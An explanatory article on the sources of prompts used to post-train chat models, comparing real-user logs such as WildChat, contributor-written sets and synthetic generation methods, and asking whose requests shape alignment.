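# Whose requests shape AI alignment when synthetic prompts replace real user queries

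## Training prompts and where they come from

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to act as assistants from large collections of example requests. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, which teaches it to predict the next word. The pre-trained model can continue a document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. It learns to do so in post-training, which *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) defines as the methods that refine a pre-trained model for specific tasks or user requirements. Much of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its users and developers intend, happens at this stage.

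Every post-training example begins with a request. Customers of an AI company supplied many of the early requests, and models now write a large share. The choice of requests determines which tasks the model is trained on, and so whose needs the training reflects.

A prompt is the message that a user, or a stand-in for a user, sends to a model, such as "Write to my landlord about the broken boiler." A response is the text the model sends back. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Paid raters used to supply most of these labels, but other models now supply many of them.

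### How a prompt enters training

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model sees a prompt together with a finished response and adjusts its parameters to make that response more probable. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. SFT minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

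Developers usually compute this loss only on the response tokens, as Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) note in *WILDTRACE*, a study of whether outsiders can detect post-training data. The prompt serves as context, so the model learns how to respond to such prompts rather than how to write them.

Preference tuning needs a prompt with two responses, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The most common method in open recipes is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

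$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move away from the reference model. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

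Reinforcement learning can use prompts that have no prewritten response. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. If all the responses get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round.

All three methods have the same outer shape. Let $\ell_\theta(x)$ stand for how badly the model does on prompt $x$, by whichever measure the method uses. Training then minimises an average over the prompt set $D$:

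$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\ell_\theta(x)] = \sum_g p_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

The right-hand side groups the prompts by kind $g$ and weights each kind by its share $p_g$ of the set. The updates to the model's parameters use the same weights.

An invented example shows how this affects a rare request. Suppose a set of two million prompts, about the size of a current open one, includes 200 from people asking in Tamil about a disputed inheritance. Excellent lawyers write all 200 responses, and training cuts the loss on them from 2 to 0, the lowest possible value. The average loss over the whole set falls by 0.0002. If the set also contains 140,000 school mathematics problems and their loss falls by only 0.01, the average falls by 0.0007, more than three times as much. With 32 examples per training step, the batch size Zhang and colleagues used for SFT, an inheritance question appears about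 once in 300 steps. Better responses can't make up for this, because response quality affects only $\ell_\theta(x)$, which is then multiplied by the request's share of the set, and a request with a share of zero has no response written for it.

This statement concerns only direct influence. It doesn't settle how well the model will handle the question, because skills transfer. A model that has practised legal letters in English and ordinary conversation in Tamil may cope with the inheritance dispute without having seen one. How far skills transfer is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement over synthetic prompts depends on the answer.

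### Users, contributors and models

Real-user prompts are those that people typed into a chatbot for their own purposes and a developer later took from a log. Contributed prompts are those that paid workers or volunteers wrote for a dataset. Synthetic prompts come from a model.

Contractors wrote the first prompts used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, because OpenAI could not collect users' instructions until it had a model that accepted them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three kinds of prompts they wrote: arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on the uses that applicants for OpenAI's API had said they planned. The first InstructGPT model, trained on this material, went into beta in early 2021. For most of the project after that, the prompts came from people using the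 beta models.

Those people were an unusual group. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical study of the system, notes that its typical users were programmers building games, copywriting tools and chatbots on top of it. OpenAI also limited its sample to 200 prompts per user ID. Such a limit helps set $p_g$ in the equation above by stopping one busy customer from counting as much as hundreds of occasional ones.

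Researchers outside the company had no customers and therefore no log of their requests. For *Self-Instruct* (2022), developers wrote 175 tasks by hand, 25 of them classification problems, and had a language model produce many more like them. An example, document or description that steers a model's prompt-writing is called a seed. The developers chose their seeds for "diverse and interesting usages" of language models, which is a sensible aim but different from matching what people ask. In March 2023 a Stanford group used the method to produce 52,000 training examples for a model named Alpaca, and many imitations followed. *REFINE-AF* (2025) still starts from the same 175 seeds, which a few people chose in 2022, and expands them into 15,000 instructions with open models from Meta and Mistral.

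Real conversations became available to outsiders at about the same time as Alpaca. ShareGPT gathered exchanges that ChatGPT users had posted online, and academics used it to build Vicuna. WildChat, a much larger log of people talking to OpenAI's models, came out in 2024. Contributors also kept writing prompts. Volunteers produced OpenAssistant, and expert workers produced a smaller set called No Robots. By then a developer with no users could mix prompts from other companies' users, contributors and language models.

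### What the open recipes contain

The Allen Institute for AI provides the clearest view of such mixing because it publishes its post-training data in full. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) lists the source of each of the 939,344 prompts in its SFT set. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) does the same for a later family of models, which includes an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that reasons at length first. The table groups the counts from both papers. "Persona" prompts are synthetic prompts that a model generated from a short description of an imagined person.

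| Source of SFT prompts | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 Think (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users) | 100,000 (10.6%) | 302,406 (14.1%) | 83,054 (3.7%) |
| OpenAssistant, No Robots (contributors) | 16,632 (1.8%) | 7,132 (0.3%) | 6,800 (0.3%) |
| Aya (multilingual collection) | 100,000 (10.6%) | 99,987 (4.6%) | 98,597 (4.3%) |
| Persona sets (models) | 284,919 (30.3%) | 254,936 (11.8%) | 223,123 (9.8%) |
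| Everything else | 437,793 (46.6%) | 1,487,651 (69.1%) | 1,856,894 (81.9%) |
| Total | 939,344 | 2,152,112 | 2,268,468 |

The persona row gives only a lower bound on the synthetic share, because models also wrote much of the last row before the total, which covers mathematics, code, science, safety tests, older language-processing exercises and logic puzzles. For instance, Olmo 3 Instruct has 227,579 examples that teach the use of software tools, and in most of them a model wrote the user's request, the tool's output and the assistant's reply.

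A model's purpose seems to affect its share of real user prompts more than its date does. Between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct, the number of WildChat prompts tripled and their share rose, so the table doesn't show a steady decline. In the Think model, which the same team built at the same time, the share is about a quarter of Instruct's. Ettinger and colleagues designed Instruct for everyday uses such as seeking advice and looking things up, and Think for hard problems.

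A source's share also depends on how often its prompts are repeated. The largest block in the Think set is 752,997 mathematics examples. The team kept the repetition in the original collection, where each problem appears 16 times with different worked solutions, so the block has roughly 47,000 distinct problems. WildChat contributes more distinct prompts, but the mathematics block has nine times WildChat's weight in the average.

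The share of real user prompts also varies in later training stages, so a developer who reports one percentage for "real data" is describing only one stage. WildChat supplies 30,248 of the 259,922 preference-tuning prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct (11.6%) and 40,701 of the 200,000 for Olmo 3 Think (20.4%). In reinforcement learning, it supplies 18,761 of 171,950 prompts for Instruct (10.9%) and 7,129 of 104,869 for Think (6.8%).

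Some prompts also fall between the three labels because they combine part of an original request with wording its author didn't choose. For reinforcement learning, the Olmo team had GPT-4.1 rewrite prompts from the Tülu 3 set for clarity. For preference tuning, models extended single prompts into longer conversations by generating the user's follow-up questions. Lambert and colleagues added formal constraints to existing instructions.

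Even when a training example uses a real user's prompt unchanged, the rest of the example can be almost entirely machine-generated. The Olmo team replaced older model responses with new ones from GPT-4.1. Many of its preference pairs combine a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model, and treat the large model's response as better without anyone comparing the two. In a pipeline like this, ordinary users influence the training examples only through their prompts.

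*It's All Training* (2026), a September paper from the French company PleIAs and several universities, presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, with questions written by a model instead of users. Models train on SYNTH in a single stage that replaces pre-training and post-training, with no separate SFT or reinforcement learning. The questions are based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some cookery and other practical pages. A model that the team trained for the purpose receives a passage and a set of randomly drawn constraints, and writes a question to fit. One constraint is the type of user, who is equally likely to be an expert, a professional or an informal reader. Another makes one question in five negative, absurd or ambiguous, so that models trained on SYNTH also learn to refuse or hedge.

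In SYNTH, Wikipedia's editors largely determine the weights in $D$, because most of the articles come from their list of "vital" topics. The top 10,000 articles contribute every section, the other 40,000 contribute only their opening summary, and each passage yields the same number of questions. About 20% of the corpus is not in English, and the paper acknowledges that English-language seeds shaped that part too. The 600-million-parameter model performs well for its size on standard benchmarks. It comes within 0.7 points of the comparable Qwen3 model on open-ended tasks and 4.7 points on multiple choice, after training on a small fraction of the text used for Qwen3. But these are small models, and the benchmarks are not samples of what users ask.

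This accounting isn't possible for the most widely used models. Lambert and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between models, in November 2024 and found that none of the top 50 had released its post-training data. Outsiders can't recover the data by testing a model either. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the Olmo 3 sets with some examples held back, then tried twelve methods of telling the included examples from the excluded ones. The best scored 0.529 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Outsiders therefore don't know whether a company with its own chatbot uses a higher or lower share of real-user prompts than the open recipes do. The share could be much higher, because the company has far more real conversations to draw on than WildChat offers.

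Other researchers reuse the open mixes, and any gaps in the prompts carry over into their work. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained their models on the Olmo 3 Instruct set while studying how writing about AI in pre-training data affects a model's later behaviour. Their best-behaved model behaved slightly worse after this post-training. They suspect this is because their tests concern deception and power-seeking, whereas the safety prompts in the Olmo set mostly concern toxic content and dangerous information. They did not isolate this cause by experiment, but it is what one would expect from the averaged objective.

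### Why developers generate prompts

The most obvious reason to use synthetic prompts is cost. Lambert and colleagues give it first, since a model can write a hundred thousand prompts without paid writers or a user base. For a new product or a narrow field, there may be no user queries to collect. The SYNTH team adapted its 600-million-parameter model to telecommunications, where specialised data is scarce, by generating questions from technical standards and Wikipedia pages. Accuracy on a telecoms test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%.

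Synthetic prompts also avoid a privacy problem. People tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their marriages, and a log can expose them even after someone has removed the names. An imagined user has no privacy to protect. Tülu 3 left out ShareGPT on legal grounds, because the users who had posted those conversations never agreed to their release or use in training. For the same reason, it removed the part of another dataset that drew on ShareGPT and rejected a third dataset entirely. It used WildChat in place of ShareGPT, so in this case the concern about consent led it to replace one set of real users with another.

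Some developers don't much like what the logs contain. The Olmo team decided early to cap WildChat at 35% of the prompts for preference tuning, and explained in a footnote: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." Lambert and colleagues nonetheless found real-user prompts important for general conversation, and both teams used them.

The strongest technical reason is control. A developer who wants a model to improve at a particular skill can commission prompts that exercise it and, for reinforcement learning, prompts whose answers a program can check. Open-ended requests, such as one for help with a difficult letter to a sister, have no answer key, so the Olmo team had to use another model to grade the responses. Mathematics, code and formal instructions came with automatic tests, and they make up about four fifths of the Think model's reinforcement learning prompts.

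Tülu 3's prompts for precise instruction-following, such as a demand for exactly three paragraphs, clearly show a drawback of control. The team wrote 33 example instructions by hand, and GPT-4o combined them with personas to produce 29,980 prompts. The instructions cover 25 types of constraint, all from IFEval, a benchmark the team also used to measure progress. The personas change who is supposed to be asking, but not the skill requested, which was chosen beforehand.

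## Who wrote the human prompts

The human-written prompts in open training sets come mainly from a few collections, most of which began in 2023. Each gave people a different reason to contribute, such as free use of a model or the chance to help build one, and so attracted a different group. The two largest collections contain almost no information about who wrote their prompts.

### Five collections and how they found people

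WildChat is the main source of real-user prompts in the Tülu and Olmo recipes. To collect the conversations, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WildChat*) put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website where machine-learning developers share models and datasets. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm their consent in a second message. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. For each conversation, it recorded the time, the country and state suggested by the IP address, the type of browser and the languages the browser accepted. It scrambled the addresses before releasing the data. Budget limits forced the team to suspend the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023.

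Based on IP addresses, 21.6% of WildChat's users were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia and 10.0% in China. Hong Kong, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan and Canada followed with smaller shares. None of the nine places Zhao and colleagues list is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

The Russian and Chinese shares are probably so high because OpenAI doesn't operate in either country, and WildChat gave people there free access to GPT models they couldn't get from OpenAI directly. WildChat was hosted on Hugging Face, so people who worked with machine learning were the most likely to find it.

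Whether a country's share is too high depends on whose requests the dataset is supposed to represent. Russia has less than 2% of the world's people, so WildChat over-represents it relative to world population. China has about 17%, so WildChat has too few Chinese users to represent the world, though too many to represent OpenAI's official customers. The location data is also approximate, because a virtual private network (VPN) can route traffic through another country and make a user in Moscow appear to be in Germany. OpenAI's own location figures have the same weakness, according to its *Download data and methodology*.

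Zhao and colleagues did not record age, gender, income or education, so any claim about these is an inference from how the service worked. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, offer several guesses. The users may be more technically skilled than average, since they found a chatbot on a developers' site. They may have lower incomes, since the service was free, or live in countries that ban ChatGPT. They may have wanted explicit material they would hesitate to request from an account in their own name. These guesses imply quite different groups of users, and only the one about location has any support in the recorded data.

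*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also drew on a free service with no registration. It contains a million conversations that visitors from 210,479 IP addresses had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. They could vote between models in the site's Chatbot Arena, and the team published regular leaderboards to keep them interested. Each record includes the text, the model's name, the detected language and moderation labels, but not the visitor's country.

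The competition between models probably affected what people typed, as Gupta and colleagues point out. Someone who wants to find the better of two models has a reason to set a riddle or a trick question instead of asking for something they need. Nearly half of the conversations were with one model, Vicuna-13B, largely because it was the default. When Zheng and colleagues sorted a sample of prompts into 20 topics, two topics contained many copies of the same template, which someone may have submitted in bulk with a script instead of typing each one.

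ShareGPT was a browser extension that let ChatGPT users publish a conversation through a link, and researchers later collected the public ones. The version that Zhao and colleagues examined has 94,145 conversations and no count of its users. Users chose to publish after seeing the model's answers, so the collection favours exchanges that someone thought worth showing to others and probably leaves out many that people preferred to keep private. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.16% of user messages in ShareGPT as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, where people agreed to share before they started and didn't have to identify themselves. The two groups differed in other ways too, so the timing of consent may explain only part of the gap.

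The people who wrote the prompts in OpenAssistant and Dolly were trying to produce good training examples. About 13,500 volunteers built OpenAssistant to create an open alternative to ChatGPT, and they wrote both the users' messages and the assistant's replies. The organisers reported that 89% of contributors identified as male and that their median age was 26. Dolly came from a 2023 staff contest at the software company Databricks, in which more than 5,000 employees wrote 15,011 examples in English.

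| Collection | Why people took part | People | Conversations | Recorded about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 204,736 IP addresses | 1,039,785 | Country, state, browser, accepted languages |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free use of 25 models, leaderboards | 210,479 IP addresses | 1,000,000 | Only the language of the conversation |
| ShareGPT | A wish to share a conversation | Unknown | 94,145 | Nothing |
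| OpenAssistant | Helping to build an open assistant | About 13,500 | 46,283 | Age and gender for the group as a whole |
| Dolly | A contest at work | More than 5,000 | 15,011 | Their employer |

A large number of conversations can come from very few people. Anthropic's early dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, which many researchers have used for preference tuning, has 338,704 conversations. Zheng and colleagues report that these came from 143 people, an average of about 2,400 each.

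Researchers can learn much more about users when they recruit a panel. PRISM comes with full profiles of its participants. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which published its first results in October 2026, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations for a year. The researchers know enough about the panel to report that mothers ask about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers do. But the project publishes only totals, so developers can't train on the conversations. It also covers only people in one country who were willing to share their chats.

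### How much a few heavy users count

Developers who sample a log at random usually sample conversations, which gives the busiest users the most weight in the training average. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to classify 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat and found that 34% involved a request for fiction. When they kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. A random sample of WildChat conversations therefore gives fiction almost five times the weight it would have if each user counted once.

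Very few people account for this difference. About 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. After merging IP addresses that seemed to belong to the same person, Gupta and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 users asked for fiction. On that estimate, roughly 200 people wrote more than a quarter of all the English conversations in WildChat, an average of nearly 800 each. One user had over 30 conversations revising a story about a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' marriage.

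A per-user limit like the one OpenAI set for InstructGPT would change the mix considerably. At 200 conversations per person, it would remove about three quarters of the fiction requested by WildChat's 200 busiest fiction users. But counting everyone equally isn't obviously fairer, since a person who uses a chatbot every day has more at stake in how well it works than someone who tried it once. The developer has to choose between weighting people equally and weighting them by how much they use the chatbot, which is what sampling conversations at random does.

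Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested whether WildChat's users resemble those of a mainstream product by comparing a later, larger release of WildChat with logs from Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. They selected 11,905 people from the logs who had used Copilot between April and September 2024 and grouped them by the number of days they were active. They then measured how much each group's mix of purposes and subjects differed from WildChat's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

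WildChat conversations were more like those of heavy Copilot users (active on 26 days or more) than those of light users (active on ten days or fewer). The divergence from heavy users was 0.19 in subjects and 0.26 in purposes, compared with 0.28 and 0.34 from light users. Programming made up 14.5% of conversations even among WildChat's least active users, compared with 5.1% for light Copilot users and about 9% for heavy ones. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical chatbot users.

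Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it is built into a search engine, and about half or more of its requests during the study were simple factual lookups. Hicke and Tomlinson also included only people who used its English-language interface. Some of the difference between the two logs must therefore come from the product. But the results fit how WildChat recruited its users, since casual users rarely look for a chatbot on a developers' website.

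Before making the comparison, Hicke and Tomlinson tried to exclude shared networks from WildChat by removing any IP address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. They removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2% of the total, which had produced 677,000 conversations, or about 21% of the log. Such an address could belong to a university, a VPN provider, an automated program or one very active user, so the 3,099 addresses may not correspond to 3,099 people. The resemblance to heavy Copilot users remained without these addresses.

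Programs sent some of the later prompts in WildChat. From September 2024, the number of daily conversations shows huge spikes, which Hicke and Tomlinson traced to large batches of identically worded requests for tasks such as translation or picking out names in a text. Someone had apparently connected software to the free service. Hicke and Tomlinson left this period out of their main analysis. A developer who keeps it will count each of these requests as another real-user prompt.

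The Copilot data contradicts one defence of such a log, that heavy users are ordinary users with more practice, so their prompts show what everyone else will ask in time. People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their first conversations, and individuals changed little afterwards. The complexity of their messages, for example, rose by only 6–10%. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than the changes within individuals. Copilot's average user did change during the study, but mainly because new people with different habits joined. A log can therefore become outdated even if everyone in it keeps asking for the same things.

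### Who uses chatbots now

Many new users have joined since these collections began, and ChatGPT has more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The company publishes statistics on them through a programme called Signals, which uses a language model to classify a monthly sample of messages from personal accounts. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the latest release, published in October 2026 and covering messages up to September.

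The balance between men and women has changed most clearly. OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender, so it estimates gender from first names. In late 2022 and early 2023, around 80% of users had typically masculine names, as The Nightly reported in *ChatGPT’s most searched*. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both started in April 2023. Neither project recorded gender, but if their visitors resembled ChatGPT's users at the time, most were men. By July 2024, people with typically feminine names sent 42.2% of ChatGPT requests, and by September 2026 they sent 51.8%.

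This near-balance doesn't hold in every country. Women appear to outnumber men most clearly in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Men appear to outnumber women most in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. A prompt set could match the worldwide figure and still contain very few requests from Pakistani women. The method works better in some countries than in others, and OpenAI omits any country where it can't classify at least half of active users. It also excludes people whose names aren't typical of either gender.

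ChatGPT's users are also getting older. Rijo reports that adults aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of requests in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026. The share from people aged 65 and over rose only from 0.9% to 2.7% in that time, though they make up about a tenth of the world's population. People under 35 still sent the majority of messages in early 2026, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes them as the largest group. The share from over-35s has since risen in nearly every country, and in France and Czechia it grew by more than ten percentage points within a year.

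All these age figures, and most of the gender figures, are shares of messages, so they give heavy users more weight, as a random sample of WildChat conversations does. If older people send fewer messages than average, they make up more than 2.7% of users.

Since July 2023, ChatGPT's weekly users have grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. But OpenAI measures each region's growth against its own starting point, so a region with few users in 2023 can grow very fast and still have few. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

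Use per person still varies widely between countries. In the first quarter of 2026, Austria ranked 11th for messages per person, while Haiti ranked 82nd, Tanzania 96th and Papua New Guinea 104th. All four were among the ten countries that had climbed fastest. OpenAI reported further gains in Latin America, Oceania and parts of Africa in the second quarter.

About a quarter of WildChat's users were in Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't operate and which Signals leaves out of its country rankings. WildChat therefore includes requests from people who are largely missing from OpenAI's statistics, but it probably has too few from the women, older people and light users who have joined ChatGPT since it was collected.

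People who don't use a chatbot appear in neither source, and they are still a majority in most countries with good estimates. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates the number of visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in member countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. On average, visitors made up 18% of the population in January 2025 and 28% a year later. Singapore had the highest rate, at 63%. The estimate leaves out AI built into other products, so some of the remaining 72% may use a language model in another form, but they would still be absent from a chatbot's logs.

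Surveys can reach people who have never typed a prompt. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* draws on a panel that Pew recruited from randomly chosen home addresses. In early 2025, 58% of adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all adults, and 20% of all adults had never heard of it. Use has grown a great deal since, but the figures show that non-users were not a random group. If future newcomers differ from existing users as much as Copilot's did, today's logs are a poor guide to what they will ask.

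### Whose chats a company can train on

Companies with their own chatbots have far larger logs than any public collection, but their data terms determine which conversations they can use. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of having their content used for training (*Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*) and lets parents control whether it trains on a teenager's chats (*Our approach to age prediction*).

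The other large developers have adopted similar arrangements. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats from personal Claude accounts if users allowed it, and asked them to choose, with permission switched on by default. Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini app linked training to the setting that saves a user's activity, so turning the setting off also kept later chats out of training. All three companies have told business customers that they don't train on those customers' data by default.

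These rules affect some kinds of work more than others. Suppose a bank employee using the bank's business account and a café owner using a personal account with the default settings ask a chatbot to check the same employment contract. Normally, only the café owner's request can enter the training set. The same rule would exclude many requests from hospitals, law firms and government offices, unless their staff use personal accounts for work.

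Opt-outs probably remove a particular group as well, since people who discuss an illness or a legal dispute have more reason to look for the privacy setting. People who opt out may also know more about how chatbots work. The combined effect is unclear because companies don't publish comparisons between people who opt out and people who don't.

The default setting also affects whose prompts are collected. A company that trains on conversations unless people object includes everyone who never opens the settings page. WildChat required people to agree before they could type anything, which excluded anyone unwilling to have their conversations published. A company log and a public log can therefore miss different people even if both start with the same users.

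The official statistics can't show who is missing from the company's log, because they have many of the same gaps. According to OpenAI's introduction to the programme (2026), Signals excludes people who have opted out of training and those who give their age as under 18. It also excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that this probably understates business and technical use. These rules cover only what enters the statistics, so they don't show which of the remaining messages OpenAI trains on.

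Signals also depends on WildChat to test its automatic classifiers. OpenAI's researchers don't read users' messages, to protect privacy, so they compared the classifiers' labels with human judgements on a sample of WildChat conversations. The classifiers may be less accurate on requests from the kinds of people who rarely used WildChat.

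## How models write prompts

A developer who has no suitable log of user queries can have a model write the prompts. The seeds the model starts from largely determine which requests it writes, and most seeds derive from text that people wrote. Synthetic prompts therefore also draw on some people's requests and interests, though often nobody chose those people.

### From a few examples to thousands

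*Self-Instruct* starts with a pool of 175 tasks from the researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington. At each step, a program lists six of these tasks and two that the model wrote earlier, and the model continues the list with new tasks. For each new task, the model also writes an answer and any input the task needs, such as an email to summarise. The program adds a new task to the pool if its wording isn't too similar to that of existing tasks. In the original experiment, the pool grew to 52,445 instructions with an average length of about 16 words.

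The model was the original GPT-3, which had no post-training and so hadn't learned from anyone's chatbot requests. Its prompts drew on the lab's examples and on the web text it was trained on. The lab's influence didn't fade as the pool grew, because six of the eight examples the model was shown each time came from the original tasks. The researchers expected the method to help most with tasks that are common in pre-training text, and warned that it might be brittle with uncommon ones. One of them checked 200 of the generated instructions and found that 92% described a valid task, but this didn't measure whether anyone needed those tasks done.

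Evol-Instruct, the method behind the WizardLM model, uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite a seed set of prompts into more complicated instructions (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *From Real to Synthetic*). GPT-3.5 may add a constraint, ask for more steps of reasoning or replace a general term with a specific one. "Suggest a birthday present for my father" might become a request for three presents under £40 for a retired engineer who dislikes gadgets, ranked with reasons. The new prompt is a better test of the model, but the topic is the same. GPT-3.5 can also be told to write a new and rarer prompt, though in the same field as the old one.

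WizardLM started from the Alpaca prompts, so its prompts are two rounds of machine writing removed from the 175 Washington tasks. Tülu 3 includes about 107,000 programming prompts generated with a version of WizardLM's method.

### Imagined users

Persona prompting is meant to bring in a wider range of people. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Persona Hub, the collection that Tülu 3 used. The team gave a model web pages and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For example, the model suggested a paediatric nurse for a guideline on injections for children. The model then named people close to each persona, and the team repeated this step up to six times. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 1,015,863,523 descriptions, usually one or two sentences long. To get a prompt, a developer gives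 a model one description and asks it to guess what that person might request.

The paper compares its billion personas to 13% of the world's population, but the personas are descriptions inferred from web pages and don't correspond to that many people. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the first step can miss people with little presence on the web, such as a child or a beggar. The second step is supposed to find the child through a nurse and the beggar through a shelter worker, so both appear as someone else's patient or client. The public release is narrower. It began with 200,000 personas, and the team added 370 million more in February 2025, all experts.

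Short descriptions of this kind often mention only a job, and the model tends to write requests about that job. In the paper's examples, a driver for a moving company asks how to get a grand piano down from a third-floor flat, and a musician asks about audio filters. A real driver might also ask about a custody hearing or a sore back, but nothing in the description would lead the model to write those requests.

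Tülu 3 used about 250,000 of these personas, and none of its persona sets was for everyday requests. Mathematics accounts for 77% of its persona prompts, Python programming for 12% and precise instructions for 11%. When Ge and colleagues asked for a mathematics problem with a linguist as the persona, the model wrote one about how often "How are you?" occurs in 100 conversations. This is a good way to vary mathematics problems, as intended, but it provides little evidence of what linguists want from a chatbot.

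For general requests, Ge and colleagues also tried showing the model real prompts from WildChat, each with a persona inferred from it. The prompts it then wrote looked more like real users' requests. This improvement came from the WildChat examples, so the habits and interests of WildChat's users also shaped the synthetic prompts.

### Questions from web pages

Zhu and colleagues also start from web pages, but they have the model imagine a situation as well as a person. They first collected 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, OpenAssistant and Dolly. They describe all seven as human data, although models wrote one of them, UltraChat. After removing non-English text and near-duplicates, they kept the 29,000 prompts that a model scored as most challenging. For each prompt, they searched Google for its main concepts, took the first result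 and had a model imagine who might have read that page and why that person asked the question.

The second half of the method reverses the process. The model receives a new web page, with some of the 29,000 worked examples as a guide. It invents a reader and a reason for that reader to consult a chatbot, then writes the reader's request. The resulting dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million prompts.

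In one of the paper's examples, the page is a scientific abstract about testing thyroid samples for cancer, which mentions that more than 20% of people have a thyroid nodule that can be felt by hand. The model invented a medical researcher who wants to design a diagnostic tool, and wrote a technical question about detecting several mutations at once. A patient who had just found a lump could have read the same page and asked something very different. The page supplied the subject, but the examples from earlier users probably made the model more likely to invent a researcher, since Zhu and colleagues had selected them for difficulty.

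### Second-hand requests

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to generate prompts without seeds, personas or documents. Chat software places special markers around each user message to show the model where the user's turn begins and ends. Xu and colleagues gave the model only the opening marker, and it wrote a plausible user message followed by the closing marker. They then sent this message back to the model in the normal way to get a response.

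Xu and colleagues repeated these two steps with two versions of Meta's Llama 3 to produce 4 million prompts with responses. In the set from the larger model, more than half of the prompts are requests for information. The next most common are requests for creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. The researchers say this mix resembles what people ask for.

The resemblance arises because developers usually introduce these markers in post-training, where the text after an opening marker is a training prompt. A model that continues the marker will therefore tend to reproduce the mix of prompts from its own post-training. Someone else wrote or generated those prompts, but Meta hasn't released Llama 3's post-training data, so outsiders can't tell who.

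A difficulty with this explanation is that SFT normally teaches a model to respond to prompts, not to write them. Xu and colleagues noticed that Magpie worked anyway, suggested that models keep an "implicit memorization" of the prompts, and left the question open.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on models whose training data is public. They gave OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the opening marker a million times, then searched its SFT set for the closest match in meaning to each result. Many results were nearly identical to a training example. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question with the same numbers and correct answer, changing only the wrong multiple-choice options. Comparing exact wording would have undercounted such cases by a factor of at least ten.

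The marker raised the average similarity between a result and its closest training example to 0.892, from 0.857 when the model started from a general marker for the beginning of a text. Each figure comes from 1,000 results.

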